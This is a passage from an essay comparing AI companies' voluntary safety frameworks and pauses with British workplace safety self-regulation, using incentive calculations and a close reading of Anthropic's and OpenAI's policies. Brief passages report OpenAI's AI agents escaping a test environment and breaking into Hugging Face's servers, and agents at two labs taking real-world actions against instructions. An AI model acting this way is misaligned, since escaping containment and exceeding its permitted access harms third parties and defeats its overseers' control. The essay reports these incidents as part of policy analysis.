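The delay's expected benefit to society is 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion. Society is better off with the delay because this exceeds the $2 billion cost. But suppose the company would bear only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. Its own expected benefit would be only $1 billion, so a company that considers only its own money will release the model on time.

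In general, such a company will delay only if

*share of the loss it bears × reduction in probability × size of the harm > cost of the delay.*

With these numbers, the company gains from the delay only if it would have to bear more than 40% of the loss. The table shows what happens when the share or the size of the harm changes, with the cost of the delay to the company fixed at $2 billion.

| Invented case | Expected benefit to society | Expected benefit to the company | Does the company delay? |
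|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion harm, company bears a fifth | $5 billion | $1 billion | No |
| $1 trillion harm, company bears half | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| $10 trillion harm, company can lose at most $200 billion | $50 billion | $1 billion | No |

The last case matters most for AI because a company cannot lose more than it has. If the harm becomes ten times larger, so does the benefit of the delay to society, but the benefit to the company does not change. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses the legal term "judgment-proofness" for this problem, in which a firm without enough assets to pay for the damage it might do has less reason to be careful. In the example, a company worth less than $400 billion would not find the delay worthwhile however large the harm, because 0.5% of $400 billion is $2 billion, the cost of the delay.

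The calculation leaves out the people who would benefit from having the model sooner. If waiting cost users $4 billion on top of the company's $2 billion, the total cost would be $6 billion, and society would be better off without the delay. A company that ignores its users' gains may therefore be too cautious. A company is likely to be too reckless when it keeps much of the gain from a release but bears little of the harm, which is the usual fear about catastrophic risks. The example also assumes that everyone knows the probabilities. Nobody can measure a change of half a percentage point in the chance of an unprecedented disaster, so a company that would rather not delay can easily persuade itself that the benefit of delaying is smaller.

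### Would a catastrophe hurt the developers too?

Defenders of self-regulation can reply that AI developers, unlike mine owners in a distant city, could be harmed by what they build. If an AI system caused a global catastrophe, the people who built it would suffer along with everyone else. The strength of this reply depends on the kind of harm.

Market pressure works well against harm to a company's own customers. A developer whose model deletes its users' files will soon lose those users. Trout argues that this pressure adds to the pressure of lawsuits when a product injures its buyers, and he sees less need for insurers to intervene in such cases. But people who have never dealt with the company cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital abroad, the patients might not even learn which model it was, and the developer might lose almost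 nothing.

A company has a strong reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin it, but that incentive is limited because the company can't lose more than it is worth. The disaster would also harm rival developers, and the company has no financial reason to prevent their losses.

The reply that companies share the public's interest in safety is strongest when the catastrophe would kill everyone. An executive who believed that a delay would cut their own chance of dying by one in 200 might well give up a lot of money for it. But a purely selfish executive would value the delay no more than if the danger threatened only the board of directors, because the other eight billion deaths would not matter to them. Real executives are not purely selfish, and some have spent years warning about these dangers, but then their conscience protects the public rather than a shared interest.

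The executive must also believe that the danger is real, because someone who doesn't will not take precautions against it, however much they would suffer from it. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many venture-funded start-ups. He also mentions the winner's curse, the tendency of the most optimistic bidder to win an auction and overpay. Similarly, if ten AI companies honestly estimate the risk of a new model, the one with the lowest estimate will be the most willing to build it, and its estimate is the most likely to be too low. Waiting may also do little to make anyone at the company safer if a rival would build the model anyway.

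Governments can raise the share of the loss that a company bears. American nuclear operators, for example, already have to help pay for a major accident at any plant. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, recommends making large developers buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a single specialised insurer that they might own jointly. An insurer can charge more for riskier conduct, so a developer would pay for some of the danger in advance, even if it could never pay for the disaster itself. However, the insurer would have to set a price for events that have never happened. Both schemes also require a law, because a company that bears only a small part of the risk has little reason to volunteer for more.

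### Who speaks for the people at risk?

If companies and the people they endanger want different amounts of safety, someone has to argue for the people in danger. British coal miners have had the right to appoint their own inspectors since 1872. In 1970 the miners' inspectors carried out over 5,500 inspections, and the Robens committee found that they worked closely with managers and government inspectors. The TUC asked the committee to extend similar legal rights to other industries. The CBI objected that consultation works only when both sides want it, and that the law cannot make them want it.

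The committee valued safety representatives and thought they should have the power to inspect, but it instead recommended a general duty to consult, which it admitted nobody could strictly enforce. The *Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977*, which took effect in October 1978, give firmer rights to representatives appointed by unions. They can inspect the workplace at least every three months, investigate hazards and complaints, and see the accident book, according to the TUC's *What rights do safety reps have*. The employer must also consult them about new technology.

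Barrett and James (1981), in *How Real is Worker Involvement in Health and Safety?*, suggest that these rights came more from the tradition of collective bargaining than from the committee's hopes of involving everyone. If so, Britain gave workers more bargaining power after building its system of self-regulation on the premise that there was nothing to bargain over.

The representatives seem to have done some good. In Leopold and Beaumont's survey, 69% of managers agreed that union involvement had led to major improvements in safety conditions, and 68% that it had lowered the injury rate. These are opinions, not injury figures, but managers had no obvious reason to flatter the unions. Safety committees also spread to smaller factories and to industries with few accidents. Workers without a recognised union had no regulations of their own until 1996, and their employers may consult them individually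 instead of through representatives, as HSE explains in *1996 regulations*.

Frontier AI does not fit this arrangement well, because most of the people in danger do not work for the company. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would mostly be strangers to the company whose model made it possible, and could not inspect its workplace or appoint a safety representative. The 1974 Act left a similar gap in British law. It protects members of the public living near a chemical works, but they cannot elect a safety representative there and depend on inspectors and politicians.

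Politicians do respond to the public, though often only after people have died. Tombs and Whyte link Britain's 2007 corporate manslaughter law to several major transport disasters, and note that attention had moved from workers to members of the public. This offers some reassurance about AI, since almost every voter is a possible victim, but much less if the first disaster is very large.

### Can AI company staff stand in for the public?

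Employees are the obvious substitute, because they may know about a danger long before anyone outside does. The best AI researchers are also hard to replace, which gives them influence that few factory workers had. But unlike a miner who inspects the tunnel where he works, they face much the same risk from a dangerous model as everyone else. Many of them also own shares in the company, so a delay can cost them money. The public has not chosen them to speak on its behalf, either.

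In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies spoke publicly in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that AI would then outpace people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work.

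The letter shows that many insiders take the danger seriously, including people whose careers depend on AI. Company leaders also signed it, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so this was not a case of workers confronting their employers. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a company statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories addressed the government and did not ask any company to stop or delay anything, because they thought competition kept each company from slowing down alone.

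Managers and staff signed the letter together, which the Robens committee might have taken as proof of an identity of interest. But an interest they share with each other is not necessarily one they share with the public. The signatories also risked little, because their employers' leaders agreed with the letter. To find out whether staff can speak for the public, we need a case in which the company objects.

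OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may be such a case. In July 2026 the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. News of the dismissals came out on 1 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees a week later.

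The two sides give different reasons for the dismissals. Korbak wrote that the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, and he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

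Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. The company may have had good grounds, since an AI developer holds secrets that would help criminals or rivals and cannot let each employee decide which ones to share. But the people who decided that the researchers had broken the rules worked for the company that METR was investigating. Even if the decision was fair, colleagues who do not know what they may share may now say less to outside evaluators. The researchers said that this was already happening and that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

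British safety representatives have stronger legal protection. The law sets out what they may do, and an employer who dismisses one for doing it can expect to lose before an employment tribunal. American law gives AI staff narrower protection. The California statute that made safety frameworks compulsory in 2025 also forbids frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the statute. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to act, but the statute does not list independent evaluators such as METR among these recipients.

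At the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers at the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Unless the law changes, any protection Altman agrees to will be another voluntary commitment, and OpenAI will decide whom it covers.

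## What happens when safety costs money or time?

The Robens committee called apathy the most important single cause of accidents at work. This is somewhat plausible, since most people go years without seeing a serious injury and can easily stop thinking about the danger. It also suits employers, because reminding people to be careful costs very little. In *Safety or Profit*, published the year after the Robens report, Theo Nichols and Peter Armstrong argued that the pressure to keep production going better explained the accidents.

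### Short cuts on the factory floor

Nichols and Armstrong closely studied a handful of factory accidents and found much the same pattern in each. Part of the production process had failed, and a worker was hurt while breaking the company's safety rules to keep it running or restart it. These failures happened often. Workers regularly dealt with them in the same dangerous way because foremen and managers pressed them to keep up output, so someone was bound to be injured eventually.

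An accident report might blame the worker, or the supervisor who should have been watching. Nichols and Armstrong thought such explanations were incomplete. A worker who wants to avoid injury may still reach into a running machine if stopping it means trouble with the foreman. Lowering the production target might prevent this, but putting up a warning poster will not.

A study of so few accidents can show that pressure sometimes produces behaviour that looks like apathy, but not how often, because a researcher who starts from injuries never counts the short cuts that hurt nobody. Settling the question would require comparing injury rates in similar factories under different levels of pressure. The committee's evidence for apathy was no stronger than the study's evidence for pressure.

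The committee blamed inattentive managers at least as much as careless workers, but production pressure can mislead even attentive people. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that freezing weather could make the rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them. Engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights, but each safe return had made the next approval easier. The launch had also been delayed several times, and by then the people who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was dangerous, when the people who wanted to launch should have had to prove that it was safe.

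Barkett and colleagues think the burden of proof has shifted in the same way at AI companies. They point to safety researchers who have left and complained publicly that their companies put products before safety. Like Nichols and Armstrong, they chose cases that ended badly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how an organisation drifts towards disaster but not how often disasters happen.

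### Why two companies might both skip a safeguard

Some of the pressure on managers comes from rival companies. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, must each decide whether to adopt a safeguard that costs $1 billion. If both make the same choice, they split the market and earn $10 billion each before other costs. A company that skips the safeguard while its rival adopts it finishes first and takes $4 billion of business from the rival. But each company that skips it also adds to the risk of a disaster that would hurt both, and that added risk costs each of them $3 billion on average. The table shows their expected profits.

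| | B adopts the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts the safeguard | A $9 billion, B $9 billion | A $2 billion, B $11 billion |
| A skips it | A $11 billion, B $2 billion | A $4 billion, B $4 billion |

If A expects B to adopt the safeguard, A can earn $9 billion by adopting it too or $11 billion by skipping it. If A expects B to skip it, A can earn $2 billion by adopting it or $4 billion by skipping it. A does better by skipping in both cases, and so does B. So both skip it and earn $4 billion each, although they would have earned $9 billion each if both had adopted it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

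With these numbers, a company skips the safeguard because it saves $1 billion and wins $4 billion of business, which together outweigh the $3 billion of extra risk to itself. If skipping won only $1 billion of business, the total gain would be $2 billion, less than the risk, and both companies would adopt the safeguard without any agreement. Competition therefore leads companies to skip only some safeguards. The table leaves out the harm to everyone else.

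Real companies face this choice again with every new model, so each could adopt safeguards for as long as the other does. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes such a scheme. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses some of its work. Other developers hear about the failure and pause related work too, and everyone resumes only after putting adequate precautions in place. In the simplest version, companies do this voluntarily, under public pressure. But a company that secretly carried on would gain most when all the others had stopped.

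### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once promised, in effect, to adopt safeguards whatever its rivals did. In 2025 it described its original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many people read this as a promise to pause if those measures were not ready.

Even the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", according to Williams and Freund's GovAI assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy's example was a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, at a time when AI could help to prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, was much less strict. It let Anthropic reduce its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. An ordinary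 careless competitor would meet this condition, although Anthropic said it would then press the American government to regulate.

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause. It promised to keep its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies did. But it moved stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing its models, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

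The company's main reason was the problem in the payoff table, except that the payoffs were in safety rather than profit. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

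Anthropic gave three other reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND had described its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

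Williams and Freund also argue that a company that has to stop its own business when it finds a danger has a reason not to find one. This is a good objection to the old policy, but it supports having someone else do the testing as much as it supports dropping the promise. Anthropic's main argument has a different weakness, which is that any developer can use it. If each of five companies believes it is more careful than the other four, each will conclude that the world is safer if it keeps going, and none will pause.

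Anthropic retained a conditional promise to delay models that it judges "highly capable", roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures are at least as good. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay.

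In other words, Anthropic will hold back when no rival is close enough to take its business, or when all its rivals are careful too. It makes no promise about a close race against a careless rival, and races in AI are usually close. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

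The change also affects what Anthropic does when it is unsure about its rivals. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if others were careless, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Such doubt used to be a reason to keep the strong safeguards and is now a reason to go ahead without them.

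### Was Anthropic right to drop it?

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but then warmed to it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which in its view meant falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception for rivals, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise and say why. They preferred the third because they thought honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed the regular risk reports Anthropic now publishes, which must explain why it went ahead.

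The two specialists worried mainly that, without its promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release models that posed unacceptable risks. A pause could also have served as a warning, and governments might have acted if a leading company had stopped work because its own model was too dangerous. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptable, along with a justification for releasing the model anyway, is unlikely to have the same effect. The specialists also feared that other companies would use the loss of the promise as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. But they were less worried than some people about losing the pause itself, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to carry it out. This is a weak defence of the framework, since its most important promise had done little to reassure them.

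Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was more binding than it was, and they agree that the company failed to correct that impression. They also think a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic was pushing at the time.

Anthropic has since softened the wording. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In version 3.4, from July 2026, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the situations it had listed. That version was still the latest on its website in early December. But a company can always choose to pause, so the new wording is mostly a statement of Anthropic's intentions.

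On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on any existing model. METR had already called it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's models crossed the threshold by mid-July. Under the earlier policies, Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards before going further, unless it used the exception for rivals. The current policy calls for ambitious security research, detailed records of how the company develops AI, and published reports on the risks. Anthropic said it was still working out what else followed from meeting the threshold.

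### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat their rivals

Other developers also link their safeguards to what competitors do. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

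Google DeepMind kept more discretion in its 2025 framework and did not set out steps like OpenAI's. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's exception is narrower than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024 because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic could have relaxed its safeguards based on a prediction. But if several companies may each weaken their safeguards when another does, one careless release could lower standards at all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far its standards could fall, though a company only slightly more careful than a very careless rival might still be careless.

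### When companies paid for safety anyway

Companies do sometimes take on the extra work that safety requires. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, including filters of the kind it had planned in 2024. Anthropic says that in cases like this it added safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, says the work took a great deal of effort. Some other companies later built similar filters.

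This is evidence against the view that companies always sacrifice safety to save money or time. But Anthropic also reports that it made the change "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and warns that stronger safeguards may cost far more. That fits the payoff table, in which companies adopt a safeguard when it loses them little business.

Delays are a harder test of voluntary safety frameworks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both announced pauses in training in the summer of 2026, while they were explaining how their AI agents had taken real-world actions against instructions. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, suggested that next time the companies should pause before they lost control of anything.

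That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly and warned that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

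Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and temporarily limited its own employees' use of one model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company could extend the six-week delay if it was not satisfied by January.

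Amodei called a six-week delay to Anthropic's big training run "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would delay dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run waits.

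Anthropic gave up roughly six weeks in its race with other companies, and the rest of the world gained two to three extra days before dangerous AI arrives. A company can evidently make a large sacrifice that barely slows the technology. But the forecast does not cover the benefit Amodei mainly wanted, a better-guarded and better-behaved model, which could be worth having even if dangerous AI arrived no later.

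Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on improving AI during the first 14 days after training it. Lifland expects this to do more than the six-week delay, postponing full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks if the company keeps it up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. This estimate uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not independent confirmation. The paper argues that the wait achieves little because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

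Some critics consider Amodei's offer to slow down far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

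The delay may not have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by about 8% on the morning of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been pleased by something else, such as the prospect of a law that would restrain Anthropic's competitors.

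Amodei (2026) believes that caution can be good for business. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to be responsible because staff and customers prefer it. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a company that skips a safeguard may lose business instead of gaining it, and companies no longer have to choose between safety and profit. He also accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real", and that leading the field to set an example speeds the field up. Mowshowitz thinks the example isn't worth the added speed, because rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices, and he considers those practices inadequate.

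### What changes when a law binds everyone?

Amodei does not want to rely on example alone, so he has proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators at AI companies. The law would let the government block the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. It would also impose a waiting period like Anthropic's own but longer, initially 60 to 90 days.

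In the payoff table, a law could make both companies better off. If a company that skips the safeguard faces an expected penalty of $3 billion, adopting it earns more than skipping it whatever the rival does. Adopting earns $9 billion rather than $8 billion if the rival also adopts, and $2 billion rather than $1 billion if the rival skips. Both companies therefore adopt the safeguard, and each makes $9 billion, which is $5 billion more than before, without paying the penalty. A developer can therefore ask for such a law out of self-interest as well as conscience. The expected penalty depends on the chance of getting caught, though, so if the authorities caught only one offender in ten, the fine would have to be $30 billion.

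A law also reduces how much a careful company needs to know about its rivals. Anthropic's conditional promises depend on evidence about other companies' models and safeguards, which Anthropic may never get. The 1974 Act imposes the same general duties on every British employer, even if its competitors are careless.

A national law binds only the companies under its jurisdiction. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and he opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* also thought that countries, like companies, were under pressure not to slow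 down alone.

Production pressure can also persist when a law applies to everyone. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing chose to modify its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, because this was quicker and cheaper and spared airlines the expense of retraining pilots in simulators. Boeing still needed the American regulator's approval, but Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf, and that the regulator's managers overruled some of their own engineers. Two of the modified 737s crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after faulty sensor data triggered software that forced their noses down. The workers in Nichols and Armstrong's study also had safety rules, and broke them to keep the machines running.

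## Can a company bind itself with rules that it interprets and amends?

A law can protect careful companies from careless rivals only if someone can tell when a company has broken it. According to Sirrs, C. R. Dale of the TUC told the Robens committee in August 1970 that Britain should keep its detailed, specific laws because general requirements were harder to enforce. An inspector can check compliance with a rule about machine guards by looking at the machine. If the law only requires the employer to keep workers reasonably safe, the employer can argue that the guard was unnecessary or that training would do just as well. Even a firm that wants to obey such a law may not know what to do.

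Sirrs places Anthony Woolf's article "The Wrong Approach" among criticisms that accused the committee of blaming workers. Robert Baldwin later called the committee's view of rules "starry-eyed". A manager who wants workers to be safe will treat a broad duty as a reason to look for dangers, but one who wants to save money will look for the cheapest interpretation they can defend.

### How British law dealt with broad duties

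Parliament chose broad duties anyway, but it did not let employers decide what the words meant. An employer first judges what is "reasonably practicable", but if HSE prosecutes, a court makes its own judgement, and the burden of proof is on the employer.

The duties were also less vague than they look, because Parliament was using ideas that the courts already knew how to apply. Myers, the former HSE official, explains that the 1974 Act turned the main principles of the common law duty of care into criminal law. Judges had worked out that duty over many years in individual cases, and had ruled on "reasonably practicable" as early as 1949.

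Approved codes of practice supplied much of the missing detail. The Health and Safety Commission could write a code or approve one from another body, such as a trade association. A company that departs from a code may have to justify itself in court, which largely answers Dale. If the code recommends a guard and the machine has none, the inspector can cite that recommendation, but an employer with a better method can still use it.

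The committee had wanted codes to replace regulations wherever possible, but Myers writes that the Commission issued codes to support regulations. New regulations covered lead in 1980, asbestos in 1987 and other hazardous substances in 1988. The 1988 regulations required employers to assess the risks, prevent or control exposure, and maintain and test their protective equipment. Much of the later detail came from Europe, where the European Commission and many governments preferred more prescriptive law. HSE also began to rely more on informal guidance, because approved codes were slow to produce and amend.

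By 1992 ministers were worried enough about the volume of rules to order a review. It found very widespread support for the 1974 framework, but concluded that safety law was "still too voluminous, complicated and fragmented". The Robens committee had made almost the same complaint twenty years earlier. Britain kept its broad duties alongside much of the specific law that Dale had asked for.

### What do AI safety frameworks require?

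*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what twelve companies had committed to do. The team, from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion, using a seven-point scale from 0% to 100%. A company scored 0% if its framework did not mention the subject, 50% if it dealt with the subject reasonably well but left important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". The overall scores are weighted averages.

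Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The team calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing treatment of every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best of every framework |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk (who decides, advises and audits) | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
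| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

The scores cover only what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The team calls its criteria aspirational, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company does 18% of what safety requires. The criteria follow a proposal by one of the team, Siméon Campos, and his co-authors. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, to write its framework, which came third. The team disclosed this and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

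The detailed scores are more useful than the totals because they show that the frameworks are much clearer about who will make a decision than about what would make it a bad one. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but none reached 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most described their danger thresholds in phrases such as "meaningful uplift", without explaining how much help to a criminal would count as meaningful. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

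Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) studied a single framework more closely in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which deals with what an object enables or encourages people to do. They sorted passages by strength: the strongest demand an action and leave no way around it, weaker ones request or encourage it, and the weakest merely allow it. They did this for three decision-makers: OpenAI's chief executive, the board's safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders who recommend safeguards.

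They concluded that OpenAI requests tests for a few dangers but does not require any. They also found that the chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or make a decision without the group. This second finding is well supported, since OpenAI wrote that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". The board's committee can reverse the chief executive's decision, but the framework does not require it to.

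Some of the paper's other conclusions are weaker. It finds no demands in the framework, partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that test no voluntary policy could demand anything, however strict its wording. The paper also says that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" dangerous abilities, because the company dropped its "low" and "medium" ratings. But OpenAI explained that those ratings had played no part in its safety work, and it had released medium-rated models before. Finally, the paper faults OpenAI for not prioritising 21 of 24 risk categories, including environmental harm and unequal performance across groups. These two are real problems, but it is reasonable to leave them out of a policy about disasters that kill thousands.

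Both studies describe texts from 2025. Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that no longer promised a pause, so the score is weak evidence about the current policy. OpenAI's framework has lasted longer. When OpenAI published a second document in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

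### One promise, word by word

The central promise in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is that OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before it deploys a model that reaches "High" capability. The word "must" makes this one of the firmer promises in any framework. The table shows who decides whether OpenAI has kept it.

| Words in the promise | Meaning in the framework | Who decides |
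|---|---|---|
| "Covered systems" | New or updated models with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address | The Safety Advisory Group, in unclear cases |
| "High capability" | In biology, for example, giving novices "meaningful" help to create a known threat | The Safety Advisory Group, from test results and other evidence |
| "safeguards" | Measures matched to each way the harm could happen, with examples but no fixed list | OpenAI's leadership, on the group's advice |
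| "associated risk" | The risk described in OpenAI's own account of how a model could lead to disaster | The Safety Advisory Group, which approves that account |
| "severe harm" | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI, which wrote the definition |
| "sufficiently minimize" | No stated level of remaining risk | OpenAI's leadership, on the group's advice |

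Everyone in the last column works for OpenAI. The board's committee oversees them, but it is part of the company too.

The promise depends most on "sufficiently minimize", which requires OpenAI to make a risk small enough rather than as small as possible. OpenAI defines how large a harm must be to count as severe, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it does not say what probability of such a harm it would accept. Suppose one set of safeguards leaves a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that kills 5,000 people (50 expected deaths), and another leaves a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.05 expected deaths). OpenAI could call either set sufficient without contradicting its framework.

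The judgment of whether safeguards are sufficient can also change without any change to the written rules. The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other developers' models already pose, so it might find the same safeguards insufficient one year and sufficient the next because a rival had released a dangerous model.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what this phrase means in practice. The group now receives a report that matches each route to disaster with a safeguard, and gives evidence of how well the safeguard works and how much risk remains. This makes a careless decision harder. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI specified what evidence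 its decision-makers should see but let them decide how much is enough.

The "reasonably practicable" standard requires British employers to weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it, and to favour safety, though it doesn't state an acceptable level of risk either.

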